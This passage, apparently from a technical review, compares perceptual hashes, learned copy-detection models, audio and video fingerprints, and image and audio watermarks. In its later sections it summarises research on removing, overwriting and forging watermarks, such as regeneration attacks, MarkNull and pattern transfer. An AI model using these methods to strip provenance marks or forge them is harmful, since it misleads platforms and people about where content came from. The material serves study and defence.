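JPEG compression mostly removes fine detail, which the hashes discard anyway. Even so, only 23% of PDQ codes stayed identical after compression, compared with 84% of pHash codes. PDQ has four times as many bits, so at least one is more likely to lie close to its boundary. A service that looks only for identical PDQ codes would miss most of the compressed copies, although their codes differ from the originals' by only two or three bits on average.

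Each Blockhash bit describes one block of the image, so a logo in the corner directly affects only the bits for the blocks it covers. In a DCT-based hash, each coefficient sums over the whole image, so the same logo shifts all the coefficients slightly and flips the bits for those near the median.

Mirroring reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd horizontal frequency and leaves the rest unchanged. The median is normally close to zero, so reversing a coefficient's sign usually flips its bit. Half of PDQ's horizontal frequencies are odd, so mirroring changes half of the bits and makes the picture look unrelated to the original. Because the effect is regular, a program can compute the codes of all eight mirrored and quarter-turned versions of the query and search for each, which is called dihedral matching.

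Crops have no such simple remedy. Removing 5% from each edge and stretching the rest back to 64 columns moves content near the edges by up to 3.2 columns. The stripes of PDQ's highest frequency are about four columns wide, so much of that content ends up under a stripe of the opposite sign. pHash keeps only broader stripes, about a seventh of the picture wide, which probably explains why the crop flips half as large a share of pHash's bits as of PDQ's. A rotation by 15 degrees moves content at the middle of each edge by about eight columns, enough to disrupt most of PDQ's frequencies.

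A border causes the same displacement and adds a strong artificial edge. It also makes unrelated pictures more alike, because they share the border. Adding borders reduced the average Blockhash distance between two unrelated photographs from 49.2% to 32.8%, but hardly changed the NeuralHash distance.

Some images fare much worse than average. JPEG compression alone flipped 114 of the 256 bits (45%) in the PDQ hash of at least one photograph. McKeown and Buchanan found such an outlier for almost every combination of hash and image modification.

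The spread of distances between unrelated pictures matters as well as their average, because a wider spread puts more unrelated pairs at small distances. If n bits were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation of the distance would be 1/(2√n), which is 3.1% for 256 bits. PDQ's was close to that, at 3.2%. Blockhash has the same number of bits but a standard deviation of 7.9%, as if it had only about 40 independent ones. Neighbouring blocks of a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so their bits repeat much of the same information, whereas PDQ's DCT separates a picture into patterns that overlap less. A wavelet-based hash had the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 12.4%, and gave 5,527 of the million photographs the same code.

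### PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA is the usual tool for recognising known child sexual abuse images, but Microsoft has not published a full description of it. According to the outline in *Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), it divides the picture into a grid of 6 by 6 cells and measures brightness gradients in each cell. It therefore works on a scale between PDQ's stripes, which span the whole picture, and the small details a neural network can pick up.

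In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published the first mathematical description of PhotoDNA in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. They reconstructed a function they call Alleged PhotoDNA, whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large database of test images. The function is piecewise linear, so within certain ranges its output changes in proportion to changes in the pixels. Because the output is a list of numbers, a small change to the image normally shifts those numbers slightly rather than flipping a bit.

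Deryck and colleagues also found that the PhotoDNA hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A red pixel with values 200, 50 and 50 and a green one with 50, 200 and 50 both sum to 300, so they have the same effect on the hash. The hash is therefore insensitive to some recolouring, but two designs that differ only in such colours get the same hash.

PhotoDNA's grid suggests that a small logo would affect mainly the cells it covers, while mirroring or cropping would move gradients into the wrong cells. Neither McKeown and Buchanan nor the soft-binding benchmark tested PhotoDNA, so their results cannot confirm this.

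### NeuralHash and the projection to bits

NeuralHash replaces the fixed measurement with a neural network. Apple designed it to recognise known abuse images on users' devices and released few technical details. According to Twenning and colleagues, the program resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, keeps its colours and rescales the pixel values to between −1 and 1. The network then turns the picture into a list of numbers called a learned descriptor. Apple trained the network on undisclosed images to give similar-looking pictures descriptors that point in nearly the same direction.

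A second step reduces this descriptor to 96 bits. For each bit, the program multiplies the descriptor z by a fixed list of numbers wᵢ, adds up the products and keeps only the sign:

bit i = 1 if wᵢ · z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Each wᵢ defines a plane through the origin, and the bit shows which side of the plane the descriptor is on. This is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar codes. A randomly drawn plane separates two descriptors at an angle θ with probability θ/180°. Two descriptors 18° apart should therefore differ in about a tenth of the bits, or roughly 10 of 96, and two at right angles should differ in about half. A slight change to a descriptor close to one of the planes can flip the corresponding bit, as with the first pixel in the four-pixel example.

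In the Flickr test, NeuralHash tolerated crops and borders much better than the DCT hashes did, with only 6% to 8% of its bits changed. Mirroring a picture changed 28% of the bits on average, which is more than expected for a match but less than for an unrelated picture. This suggests that the network learned to ignore mirroring only partly.

### How contrastive training creates invariance

Matching systems can also compare learned descriptors without first reducing them to bits. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for descriptors that point in the same direction and 0 for descriptors at right angles.

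SSCD, the copy-detection network introduced in the first section, gets its tolerance of edits from contrastive training. The developers take a picture, alter it at random in two ways, and treat the results as copies of each other. Other pictures serve as negatives. If s⁺ is the similarity of the two copies and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities to the negatives, a typical training loss is

L = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) ].

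The constant τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1, the copies have a similarity of 0.8, and the two negatives have similarities of 0.6 and 0.1. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss 0.13. If training raises the copies' similarity to 0.9 and lowers the closer negative's to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.007. The negative at 0.1 barely affects the loss in either case, so training concentrates on the pictures the network is most likely to confuse.

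Over many pictures, the network can reduce this loss only by relying on features that survive the alterations and differ from picture to picture. If the training alterations include crops, a feature that depends on the exact distance from the edge is of little use. The loss does not reward tolerance of alterations absent from training, so the choice of alterations largely determines which changes the network learns to ignore. SSCD also uses entropy regularisation, a loss term that spreads the descriptors of different pictures more evenly, so that one threshold suits more of them.

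The winning entry in the descriptor track of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge (ISC21) uses the same principle with a large memory bank of earlier descriptors, which provides many more negatives at each step. It also corrects each finished descriptor by subtracting the descriptors of similar but unrelated images.

DINOv2 produces general image descriptors for many tasks and was not trained to find copies. Its training teaches a network to reproduce, from small crops of a picture, the output that a slowly updated version of itself gives for larger crops. This encourages similar descriptors for a part and the whole, which is useful against cropping. DINOv2-S produces descriptors of 384 numbers, and the larger DINOv2-B produces descriptors of 768.

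Although DINOv2 describes what a picture shows, it rarely confused different photographs of the same product. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new photographs of registered products, using the threshold that let 1% of unregistered queries match. DINOv2-S matched almost none of the new photographs to the registered ones, DINOv2-B matched 0.3%, and SSCD matched the most, at 0.7%. DINOv2 did, however, confuse recoloured versions of registered photographs with the originals.

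### Which copies the image methods find

The table compares these methods on the soft-binding benchmark across all 35 image transformations. "Ranked first" is the share of altered copies whose original came first in the search. "Detected" is the share whose score also passed a threshold set for a pair-level false-match rate of one in ten million, meaning one false match per ten million comparisons of an unregistered query with a reference.

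| Method | Stored size | Ranked first | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 1 kB | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD | 2 kB | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 3 kB | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 1.5 kB | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| PDQ, dihedral matching | 32 bytes | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-S reduced to 256 bits | 32 bytes | 83.2% | 51.9% |
| PDQ | 32 bytes | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| ISCC, 64 bits | 8 bytes | 55.8% | 42.7% |
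| pHash, 64 bits | 8 bytes | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| aHash | 8 bytes | 50.3% | 0.0% |

These averages depend on the mix of transformations. All methods worked almost perfectly after compression, resizing and most changes of brightness and colour, so the gap in the table comes mainly from geometric changes other than resizing. The methods would differ much less on a service that receives mainly recompressed copies.

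After a centred crop that keeps 70% of each side, PDQ ranked the right original first for 0% of copies and ISCC for 12%, compared with 91% for DINOv2-S and 98% for SSCD. The crop moves content near the edges by almost ten of PDQ's 64 columns, more than the width of two stripes of its highest frequency. The learned models receive the same stretched picture, but they were trained to give a crop and its source similar descriptors. PDQ also scored 0% after a 15-degree rotation. Dihedral matching raises detection from 49.5% to 54.6% by recovering mirrored copies and quarter turns, but it cannot recover copies rotated by 15 degrees.

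ISCC's border trimming made it the only hash that survived padding, with 100% of the originals ranked first after the team added a 25% border. Under random noise, ISCC ranked only 52% of the originals first, while PDQ ranked 100%, even though ISCC's coarser grid should average out noise at least as well as PDQ's. Trimming may explain this weakness too. Noise makes a white margin less uniform, so the program may trim the noisy copy differently from the original, which shifts everything that remains. The benchmark's product photographs often have such margins, so ISCC may do better on pictures that fill the frame.

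Every method did worst on overlays. The team placed a registered picture at half size on another photograph, so the original covered only a quarter of the result. The ISC21 winner found 58% of these originals, DINOv2 at best 21%, and the hashes none. In a screenshot template, the figures were 18%, 4% and none. A single code for the whole picture mixes the original with its surroundings, so keypoints suit these queries better.

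A fingerprint can rank the right original first and still fail to detect a copy if unrelated pictures score almost as well. aHash ranked the right original first for half of the copies but detected none at the required false-match rate. On product photographs with white backgrounds, its 64 bits mostly encode the object's outline, and many products share an outline. The learned descriptor from OpenCLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, has the same problem. It ranked 86.4% of the originals first but detected only 35.6%, probably because different products with similar captions have similar descriptors.

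Reducing DINOv2-S descriptors to 256 bits by projection, as NeuralHash does with its own descriptor, lowered detection from 61.2% to 51.9%. The 256-bit version, which takes the same storage as PDQ, detected slightly fewer copies than PDQ with dihedral matching but ranked the original first far more often. The reduction worsened ranking only a little, but it worsened the separation between true copies and the closest unrelated pictures much more.

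The same file can also produce different fingerprints on different computers. The team fingerprinted the same 200 files on two machines with different processors. PDQ, ISCC and the DCT and difference hashes gave the same bits on both, and the learned descriptors agreed to within 0.00014 in cosine similarity. But the Marr–Hildreth hash, which records edges, differed for 89% of the files, and for 23 files it differed so much that their two hashes no longer matched. The wavelet hash differed for 14%. Both methods depend on calculations that processors round differently, and a tiny rounding difference flips any bit whose value lies on the boundary between 0 and 1. An operator who computes references on one machine and queries on another should test for this first.

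### Why DISC21 flatters some models

The ISC21 winner and SSCD were both trained on DISC21, the dataset from the 2021 challenge, and many papers report results on it. Kazempourradi and colleagues repeated their test on part of DISC21 with 25,000 references. For this test they used micro-average precision, which ranks the best matches of all queries together by score and equals 1 when every correct match ranks above every wrong one.

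| Method | Product photographs | DISC21 |
|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 0.815 | 0.917 |
| SSCD | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| DINOv2-S | 0.703 | 0.444 |
| PDQ | 0.520 | 0.295 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the two trained on DISC21 did better there than on the product photographs, while the others did much worse. The top model's lead over DINOv2-S was 0.11 on products and 0.47 on DISC21. DISC21's queries were made with the same image-alteration library that the developers used in training. Contrastive training teaches a network to ignore the alterations it sees, so DISC21 tested these two models on the kinds of alterations they had been trained to ignore. The type of picture also matters, since DISC21 contains ordinary photographs rather than product shots.

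Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that published DISC21 scores overstate the advantage of these models on other content. The models still led on the product photographs, but by a smaller margin. An operator choosing a method should test it on pictures from the intended service, altered in ways that the model's developers did not use. Licensing may rule out both models for a commercial service before any testing, because DISC21 permits only non-commercial research and the benchmark therefore treats them as unavailable for commercial use.

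### Audio fingerprints

An audio fingerprint starts from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment. Chromaprint, an open-source system, groups this energy into the twelve notes of the musical scale, so a C in any octave counts as the same note. It then compares the energy of nearby notes and moments and records the results as short binary codes, several per second. To compare a query with a stored recording, the program finds codes that appear in both, picks the most common time offset between them, and counts the bits that differ at that offset.

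Landmark systems such as audfprint keep only the strongest peaks in the spectrogram. Each landmark combines two nearby peaks and consists of their frequencies and the time between them. A query matches a reference if many of its landmarks occur there with the same time offset. This resembles keypoint matching, except that the matches must share a time offset instead of a homography.

The third system in the table is NMFP, a neural network trained with contrastive learning to compute a descriptor for each second of music. The "Detected" column gives the average detection rate across all 20 audio transformations, with the threshold set so that 1% of unregistered queries match. Each of the other columns shows how often the original ranked first after a single transformation.

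| Change | Chromaprint | audfprint | NMFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes, detected | 70% | 66% | 86% |
| 5 seconds out of 30 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Other music mixed in at equal loudness | 27% | 88% | 91% |
| Simulated re-recording | 45% | 85% | 100% |
| Pitch raised by 2 semitones | 1% | 7% | 6% |

Compression, resampling and moderate noise did not harm any of these systems, because they leave the main notes and peaks where they were. A pitch shift moves all of them: raising a recording by two semitones multiplies every frequency by about 1.12, so peaks at 440 and 660 hertz move to 494 and 741. The landmark made from the shifted peaks no longer matches the one in the registry, although a listener still recognises the tune. In Chromaprint, the energy moves two notes along the scale, so each comparison involves different notes. Changing the speed shifts the frequencies and also alters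 the time between peaks.

Mixing in other music hurts Chromaprint more than audfprint for a similar reason. The added sound changes the energy of nearly every note, which affects many of Chromaprint's comparisons, but the strongest peaks, which audfprint relies on, often still stand out. The result depends on the background music. In an earlier run with different background tracks, NMFP found about half as many originals. NMFP's overall lead should also be treated with caution because it was trained on music from the same archive as the test, and the team could not exclude its training tracks.

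The ISCC audio code condenses a file's entire Chromaprint series into a single code of 64 or 256 bits, which saves space but discards timing information. It found a 5-second excerpt in only 10% of cases, while Chromaprint found every one. CLAP, a network that describes the content of a sound, was the only system to withstand the pitch shift, ranking the correct match first in 91% of cases. But under moderate noise it did so only 17% of the time, and it detected just 39% of altered recordings overall.

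### Video fingerprints

The simplest video fingerprint is a series of image fingerprints. vPDQ computes a 256-bit PDQ code for selected frames, one per second in the benchmark. It scores a reference video by the share of query frames whose code differs by at most 31 bits from that of some reference frame, regardless of frame order.

TMK+PDQF, which Facebook developed with academics from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, keeps more information. It takes PDQ's measurements before they are converted to bits and sums them over the clip, both unweighted and weighted by waves of different periods. A program can use these sums to estimate how well two clips match at different time offsets. The fingerprint of a five-second clip takes up about 263 kilobytes, compared with 157 bytes for vPDQ.

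vPDQ and TMK+PDQF both inherit PDQ's weakness to crops. After a crop that kept half of each side, vPDQ ranked the original first for 0% of videos, TMK+PDQF for 1.7%, and averaged SSCD descriptors for 98%. After a simulated screen recording, vPDQ scored 0% and TMK+PDQF 99%. Rounding probably explains this difference. Small shifts in every frame can move all of vPDQ's codes more than 31 bits from the original's, while the unrounded measurements that TMK+PDQF uses still resemble the original's.

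Averaging gives clips from the same film similar descriptors, so the match threshold has to be higher. SSCD's averaged descriptors ranked 95.8% of all altered clips correctly but detected only 54.3% at the threshold, compared with 63.1% for TMK+PDQF and 57.7% for vPDQ. These rates are rough because the team had only 20 unregistered clips for setting the thresholds. The thresholds were meant to let 1% of unregistered queries match, but they let through between 3.2% and 6.8% in the test.

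## Marking content with a watermark and reading it back

Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark changes the content, so it has to be too faint to notice yet strong enough to survive later processing.

### Adding a keyed pattern

Additive spread-spectrum marking is the easiest design to analyse. A secret key seeds a random-number generator, which produces a pattern of n values sᵢ, each +1 or −1. The encoder adds the pattern to the pixel values xᵢ at a strength α:

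yᵢ = xᵢ + α · sᵢ.

The detector regenerates the pattern from the same key and computes the correlation

c = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ · yᵢ = α + (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ · xᵢ.

The α on the right appears because sᵢ · sᵢ is always 1. The other term is interference from the picture itself. It is usually small, because the pattern is unrelated to the picture and the positive and negative products mostly cancel. The detector reports a mark if c passes a threshold. Here is an example with eight pixels and a strength of 2:

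| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 102 | 99 | 101 | 100 | 98 | 101 | 99 |
| Pattern | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| Marked | 102 | 100 | 101 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 103 | 97 |

The correlation is −0.5 before marking and 1.5 after, so a threshold of 1 separates the two. A detector with the wrong key, such as one producing the pattern + + − − + + − −, gets 0 from the marked pixels. If someone shifts the marked pixels one place to the right and moves the last one to the front, even the correct key gives −1.25, and the detector misses the watermark.

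Real pictures vary much more than these eight pixels, but they also have many more pixels. Once the detector has subtracted the mean brightness, the interference has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the picture's brightness and n is the number of pixels. If σ is 40 grey levels, the interference in a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a standard deviation of 0.04 grey levels. A mark of one grey level is then 25 standard deviations above zero, and the marked picture still has a PSNR of 48.1 decibels. In a piece of 100 by 100 pixels, the same mark is only 2.5 standard deviations above zero.

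To carry a payload, the encoder uses a separate pattern for each bit, adding it for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0. The decoder reads each bit from the sign of the correlation with that bit's pattern. As the number of bits grows, each bit gets a smaller share of the permitted change.

Kazempourradi and colleagues credit Cox and colleagues with introducing this method for multimedia. Cox's version adds the pattern to perceptually significant transform coefficients, which describe the picture's visible structure, instead of to individual pixels. An attacker who disturbs those coefficients also damages the picture. But the detector still has to line up its pattern with the marked content. In a simulation in Yang's *Asymmetric Optical Image Watermarking* (2026), a correlation detector found its mark in 99.8% of unaltered images, but in none of them when its scale was off by 1%.

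### Learned encoders and decoders

Most recent watermarks replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks that developers train together. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe this training for the invisible mark that Google puts on its AI-generated images. The encoder f takes a picture x and a random payload c and returns a marked picture. A random transformation τ, such as compression or a crop, damages the marked picture, and the decoder g tries to recover the payload. Training looks for the two networks that

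minimise E[ ℓ( g(τ(f(x, c))), c ) ] while keeping d(x, f(x, c)) ≤ ε.

Here E is the average over pictures, payloads and transformations, the loss ℓ grows with the number of wrong bits, and d measures the visible difference, which must stay below ε. Training uses the errors to adjust both networks. The encoder learns to put its signal where it survives the transformations, and the decoder learns to read damaged signals. Some operations, such as JPEG rounding, need special treatment because they provide no useful gradient. The watermark MBRS handles JPEG rounding by mixing real and simulated compression in every training batch.

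As with contrastive training, the networks become robust only to the kinds of damage included in training. Training also optimizes average success over random transformations, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Gowal and colleagues call training against the worst case largely unsolved.

TrustMark, an image watermark from Adobe, embeds 100 bits in each image: 61 for the payload, 35 for error correction and 4 for the version. PixelSeal, from Meta, carries 256 bits without error correction. Its developers trained it without the usual pixel-by-pixel measures of visual difference, relying instead on an opposing network that tries to detect the mark. AudioSeal trains its detector to locate marked passages within a longer recording. Its training also accounts for auditory masking, the tendency of loud sounds to hide quieter ones.

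All of these designs trade off payload, robustness and invisibility, and invisibility is the hardest to measure. Google's team used PSNR and SSIM only to compare versions and relied on people for the final judgement. In internal tests, team members saw the original and the marked picture side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team aimed for a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform pictures were difficult to mark invisibly because they have little texture to hide a signal in.

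### Marks made during generation

An image generator can also produce pictures that already carry a mark. A latent diffusion model starts from random noise in a compressed representation, removes the noise step by step, and converts the result to pixels with a decoder network. Stable Signature retrains the decoder so that every picture it outputs contains the same binary signature.

Tree-Ring instead marks the starting noise by writing concentric rings into its Fourier transform. To check a picture, the verifier runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. Tree-Ring signals only that a mark is present, but a successor, Gaussian Shading, encodes payload bits in the choice of noise values. The PRC watermark sets the signs of the noise with a pseudorandom error-correcting code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish PRC's noise from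 ordinary noise.

Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, apply the spread-spectrum formula to the starting noise. If gᵢ is ordinary Gaussian noise, the marked value is

zᵢ = (gᵢ + α · sᵢ) / √(1 + α²).

The division keeps the variance at 1, the variance the generator is designed for. The verifier correlates 1,000 recovered noise values with the pattern. Running the generator backwards introduces errors that weaken the correlation, but in Ko and Kim's tests the average score of marked images was still at least five times the threshold.

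The starting noise influences the whole layout of a picture, so a picture generated from marked noise has no nearly identical unmarked version. This matters for the removal proofs below. But these methods cannot mark an existing photograph, and checking for the mark is slow because it requires running the generator backwards. Google chose to add its mark after generation, partly so that one decoder could work with all its models and partly because it expects to run detection orders of magnitude more often than embedding.

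### Surviving ordinary changes

The soft-binding benchmark tested only marks that an operator can add to existing content. The table gives results for 85 images after JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting on sharing platforms. Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right.

| Watermark (strength) | Payload bits | PSNR | Bits correct | Whole payload correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal (0.15) | 256 | 48.3 dB | 98.8% | 31.8% |
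| PixelSeal (0.2, default) | 256 | 45.9 dB | 99.8% | 76.5% |
| Video Seal (0.2, default) | 256 | 44.8 dB | 99.7% | 65.9% |
| TrustMark-P (1) | 61 | 49.4 dB | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| TrustMark-Q (1, default) | 61 | 42.1 dB | 99.9% | 100% |

PixelSeal at strength 0.15 and TrustMark-P decode nearly the same share of bits correctly with similar image quality, yet TrustMark-P recovers the whole payload three times as often. This is because TrustMark can repair a few errors, while PixelSeal needs all 256 bits to be correct. If PixelSeal's errors were independent, only 4.5% of its payloads (0.988²⁵⁶) would be perfect. In fact 31.8% were, so the errors must cluster in certain images. Small pictures did worst, probably because they have fewer pixels for each bit.

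The wrong bits are a problem for a service that has to look up an unknown identifier, because it needs every bit to be correct. A checker who already knows which payload to expect can tolerate them, and every PixelSeal image passed such a test. The next section explains that test and the false detections that TrustMark's error correction causes.

Crops did far more damage than compression. After a crop to 70% of each side, TrustMark read only 59.8% of its bits correctly, too few for its error correction to repair the rest. After a crop to half of each side, TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than chance, while PixelSeal still read 82.6% of its bits correctly. The Watermark Anything Model, which predicts for every pixel whether it carries a mark, read 96.4% correctly.

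Making a watermark stronger can make it less robust. Video Seal at strength 0.4 kept all its bits after ordinary H.264 video compression, but at 1.1 it kept 95.4% and recovered no complete payload. It also did worse at 1.1 after every other transformation, and the picture quality fell sharply. Kazempourradi and colleagues give two reasons: the compression itself degrades such a strong signal, and the decoder was not trained at that strength. The comparison uses only six clips, but the difference is large enough to give operators reason to test before raising the strength.

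For audio, AudioSeal's base model recovered its complete 16-bit payload from 97.8% of recordings after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second. WavMark recovered its complete payload from every recording, but it lowered speech quality somewhat and took six to seven times as much computing time. AudioSeal's streaming model did as well as the base model on MP3, but its accuracy fell to chance when the team converted recordings to a sampling rate of 8 kilohertz and back, as telephone systems do. Most of the streaming model's watermark signal lies between 4 and 6 kilohertz, and a recording sampled at 8 kilohertz keeps nothing above 4 kilohertz. The base model's signal lies mainly below 2 kilohertz, and 99.9% of its bits survived the same conversion.

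The 14 image transformations in these tests included no rotation, mirroring or added noise, which Gowal and colleagues list among the changes that watermark studies often overlook. They also criticise testing at a single strength, since a network can be more sensitive to a small rotation than to a quarter turn. The benchmark team also found that Intel-type and ARM machines decoded some watermark bits differently because they converted video colours differently.

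### What the removal proofs assume

Zhao and colleagues proved that an attacker can remove pixel-level invisible marks by adding noise to a picture and reconstructing it with a generative model. The core of the argument is a comparison of two distributions. Suppose the mark changes the picture by an L2 distance of Δ, and the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Even a detector that knows the original picture and the exact mark now has to distinguish two bell curves whose centres are Δ/σ standard deviations apart. If it raises a false detection with probability a, its probability b of missing the mark satisfies

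b ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Δ/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ/σ = 1 and a false-detection rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the detector misses at least Φ(1.33), or 91%, of the marked pictures. Reconstruction cannot restore the lost information, because the model sees only the noisy version.

The result depends on the ratio Δ/σ. A mark that changes every pixel of a 512 by 512 greyscale picture by one grey level has a Δ of 512, so a ratio of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 512 levels, twice the brightness range. Practical attacks therefore add noise to a compressed representation, where a faint pixel pattern causes a much smaller shift. The proof shows that enough noise removes the mark, but not that the reconstruction still looks like the original.

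Saberi and colleagues expressed a similar limit as a trade-off between missed and false detections. In the two-curve example, the errors satisfy

a + b ≥ 2Φ( −Δ / 2σ ).

At a ratio of 1, the two error rates add up to at least 62%. The operator can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, but cannot reduce the total below 62%. At a ratio of 4, the minimum total is 4.6%, so a mark that makes a large change can remain detectable.

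Neither argument rules out marks tied to layout or meaning. With Tree-Ring, the difference between the marked picture and anything the generator would have produced without the mark can be far larger than the noise covers, so Δ is large and the bounds are weak. An attacker might still find another way to remove such a mark.

*Watermarks in the Sand* argues more broadly that strong watermarking is impossible, even for marks tied to meaning. A watermark is strong if nobody can remove it without substantially lowering quality. As Yang summarises it, the result requires a quality oracle, a perturbation oracle and a mixing assumption. The quality oracle judges whether a picture is still good enough, and the perturbation oracle proposes random changes that often preserve quality. The attacker keeps only the changes that pass, so the picture drifts through the set of acceptable pictures. Under the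 mixing assumption, this drift eventually makes the result almost independent of the starting picture. If the detector fires on 1% of acceptable pictures in general, it will then fire on about 1% of the attacker's results, even if the key is secret.

The amount of work the attack takes depends on the number of steps in the drift, which the argument does not establish for any real system. Whether the attack works can also depend on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants any convincing picture of a street protest can accept a very different one, but republishing a particular photograph requires a quality judge that also rejects pictures that don't closely resemble it. That makes the set of acceptable pictures much smaller, and random changes may never reach one in which the detector no longer finds the mark.

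### Removal in experiments

WAVES, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to test image watermarks against regeneration and adversarial attacks as well as ordinary distortions. That year, the NeurIPS conference hosted a watermark removal challenge called "Erasing the Invisible". According to *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), attackers in the challenge who knew the watermarking method, but not its secret key, removed marks more effectively than those who didn't know the method.

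Later attacks need less knowledge. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker with no access to the detector and no information about the watermark, only a public image generator similar to the one that made the pictures. Their attack estimates how a picture relates to the noise it was generated from, then weakens that relation while keeping the picture close to the original. They compared it with earlier attacks on nine watermarks, using 100 images for each.

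The table shows the percentage of bits that the decoder still read correctly, where 50% is chance. Tree-Ring has no payload, so its figures are the percentage of images in which the detector found the mark, at a false-detection rate of 1%. The last column is the team's own composite score for image quality, averaged over all nine watermarks. Higher scores are better.

| Treatment | Stable Signature | Gaussian Shading | PRC | Tree-Ring | Quality |
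|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| JPEG compression | 79.8 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 91 | – |
| Regeneration, autoencoder | 62.7 | 98.6 | 84.5 | 83 | 3.42 |
| Regeneration, diffusion model | 48.8 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 78 | 3.78 |
| Guided regeneration (CtrlRegen+) | 47.6 | 91.9 | 52.2 | 31 | 3.33 |
| Next-frame prediction | 48.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 0 | 1.58 |
| UnMarker | 93.4 | 99.5 | 91.5 | 46 | 3.02 |
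| MarkNull | 49.1 | 41.6 | 51.2 | 43 | 3.93 |

Simple regeneration with a diffusion model erased Stable Signature and barely affected Gaussian Shading, as the theory suggests. But next-frame prediction, which treats the picture as a video frame and generates a plausible next one, removed all the noise-based marks, though it visibly changed the content. MarkNull brought the two payload marks close to chance with much less damage to the image, but left Tree-Ring detectable in 43% of images.

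Some of these numbers overstate the removal. Gaussian Shading's 41.6% is below chance, so the attack tended to invert bits instead of randomising them. A detector that also checked for inverted payloads might recover some evidence. The setting also favoured the attacker, because most of the marked images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the attacker used a closely related public model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

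Results conflict for UnMarker, a 2025 attack that needs no knowledge of the watermark. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that it worked more than half the time across different models, and its targets included SynthID and Stable Signature. But in Cao and colleagues' tests, Stable Signature kept 93% of its bits after the attack. They used the original paper's settings, so the difference may come from the images or the criterion for success. An operator should therefore check how a study defined removal before relying on its success rate.

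*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* tested an approach that takes even less effort, embedding a second watermark over the first. In 48 pairings of attacking and attacked watermarks on two datasets, marks added after generation generally did not survive a second application of the same method. The attacker needs only a working encoder, which anyone can run if the developer has published it. The overwritten content can also contain someone else's payload, which would lead a provenance service to the wrong record.

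Removing a watermark often leaves detectable traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) trained detectors to recognise the output of six removal methods, and all six detectors could distinguish processed pictures from clean ones, with false alarms on about 1% of clean pictures. The detectors recognised the output of a method that removed the mark from only 2 of 186 pictures and of another that removed it from 334 of 500, so the traces did not depend on successful removal. A platform can use such a detector to identify processed pictures, but not to recover the payload. The team trained each detector on the attack it had to recognise, so the detectors may miss new attacks.

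Audio watermarks are no safer. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) reports a comparison of 22 audio watermarks under 109 attack configurations, in which none survived every distortion. It also cites AudioMarkBench, in which AudioSeal, WavMark and a third method failed against white-box attacks, black-box attacks and attacks made with no access at all.

### Copying a mark onto other content

Ko and Kim describe earlier research by Müller and colleagues in which attackers without access to the detector extracted the pattern from a single marked picture and transferred it to others. If the detector is public, an attacker can also adjust a picture until its score passes the threshold.

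Forged marks can also deceive other systems. *The Watermark Shortcut* studied synthetic speech detectors trained on data in which the fake recordings had watermarks. The detectors learned to rely on the watermark, so removing it made fake recordings pass as real, and adding it made real recordings look fake. A detector trained on unmarked recordings had neither weakness, so developers should keep watermarks out of their training data, or at least balance them between real and fake recordings.

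A forged watermark can do more harm than a missing one, because people may treat it as evidence that a named company's system produced the content.

### Defences and their limits

Tying the mark to the picture's layout defeats attacks that only filter out faint patterns, but MarkNull and next-frame prediction can still remove it. Secret keys and cryptographic constructions protect against dangers other than removal. For example, the PRC watermark's code hides the mark from anyone without the key, but three of the attacks in the table reduced recovery of the mark to near chance without detecting it.

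Gowal and colleagues train SynthID to make the pattern depend on the picture, so a pattern copied from one picture is unlikely to work on another. They also recommend that the same prompt and random seed always produce the same marked picture, since an attacker could otherwise compare several marked versions and isolate the mark. A service can choose not to mark nearly uniform pictures, where the pattern is easiest to expose.

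Yang's design ties the mark to the content with a digital signature. The signer computes 255 bits from the coarse structure of the picture, much as pHash does, and signs them together with a short message. The encoder hides the signature in the picture, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone copies the mark to another picture, the 255 bits no longer match the picture and the check fails. In simulation, at least 99.5% of 877 marked images passed the check after compression and downscaling, and the verifier accepted none of 40,670 unmarked images. The tests did not include crops.

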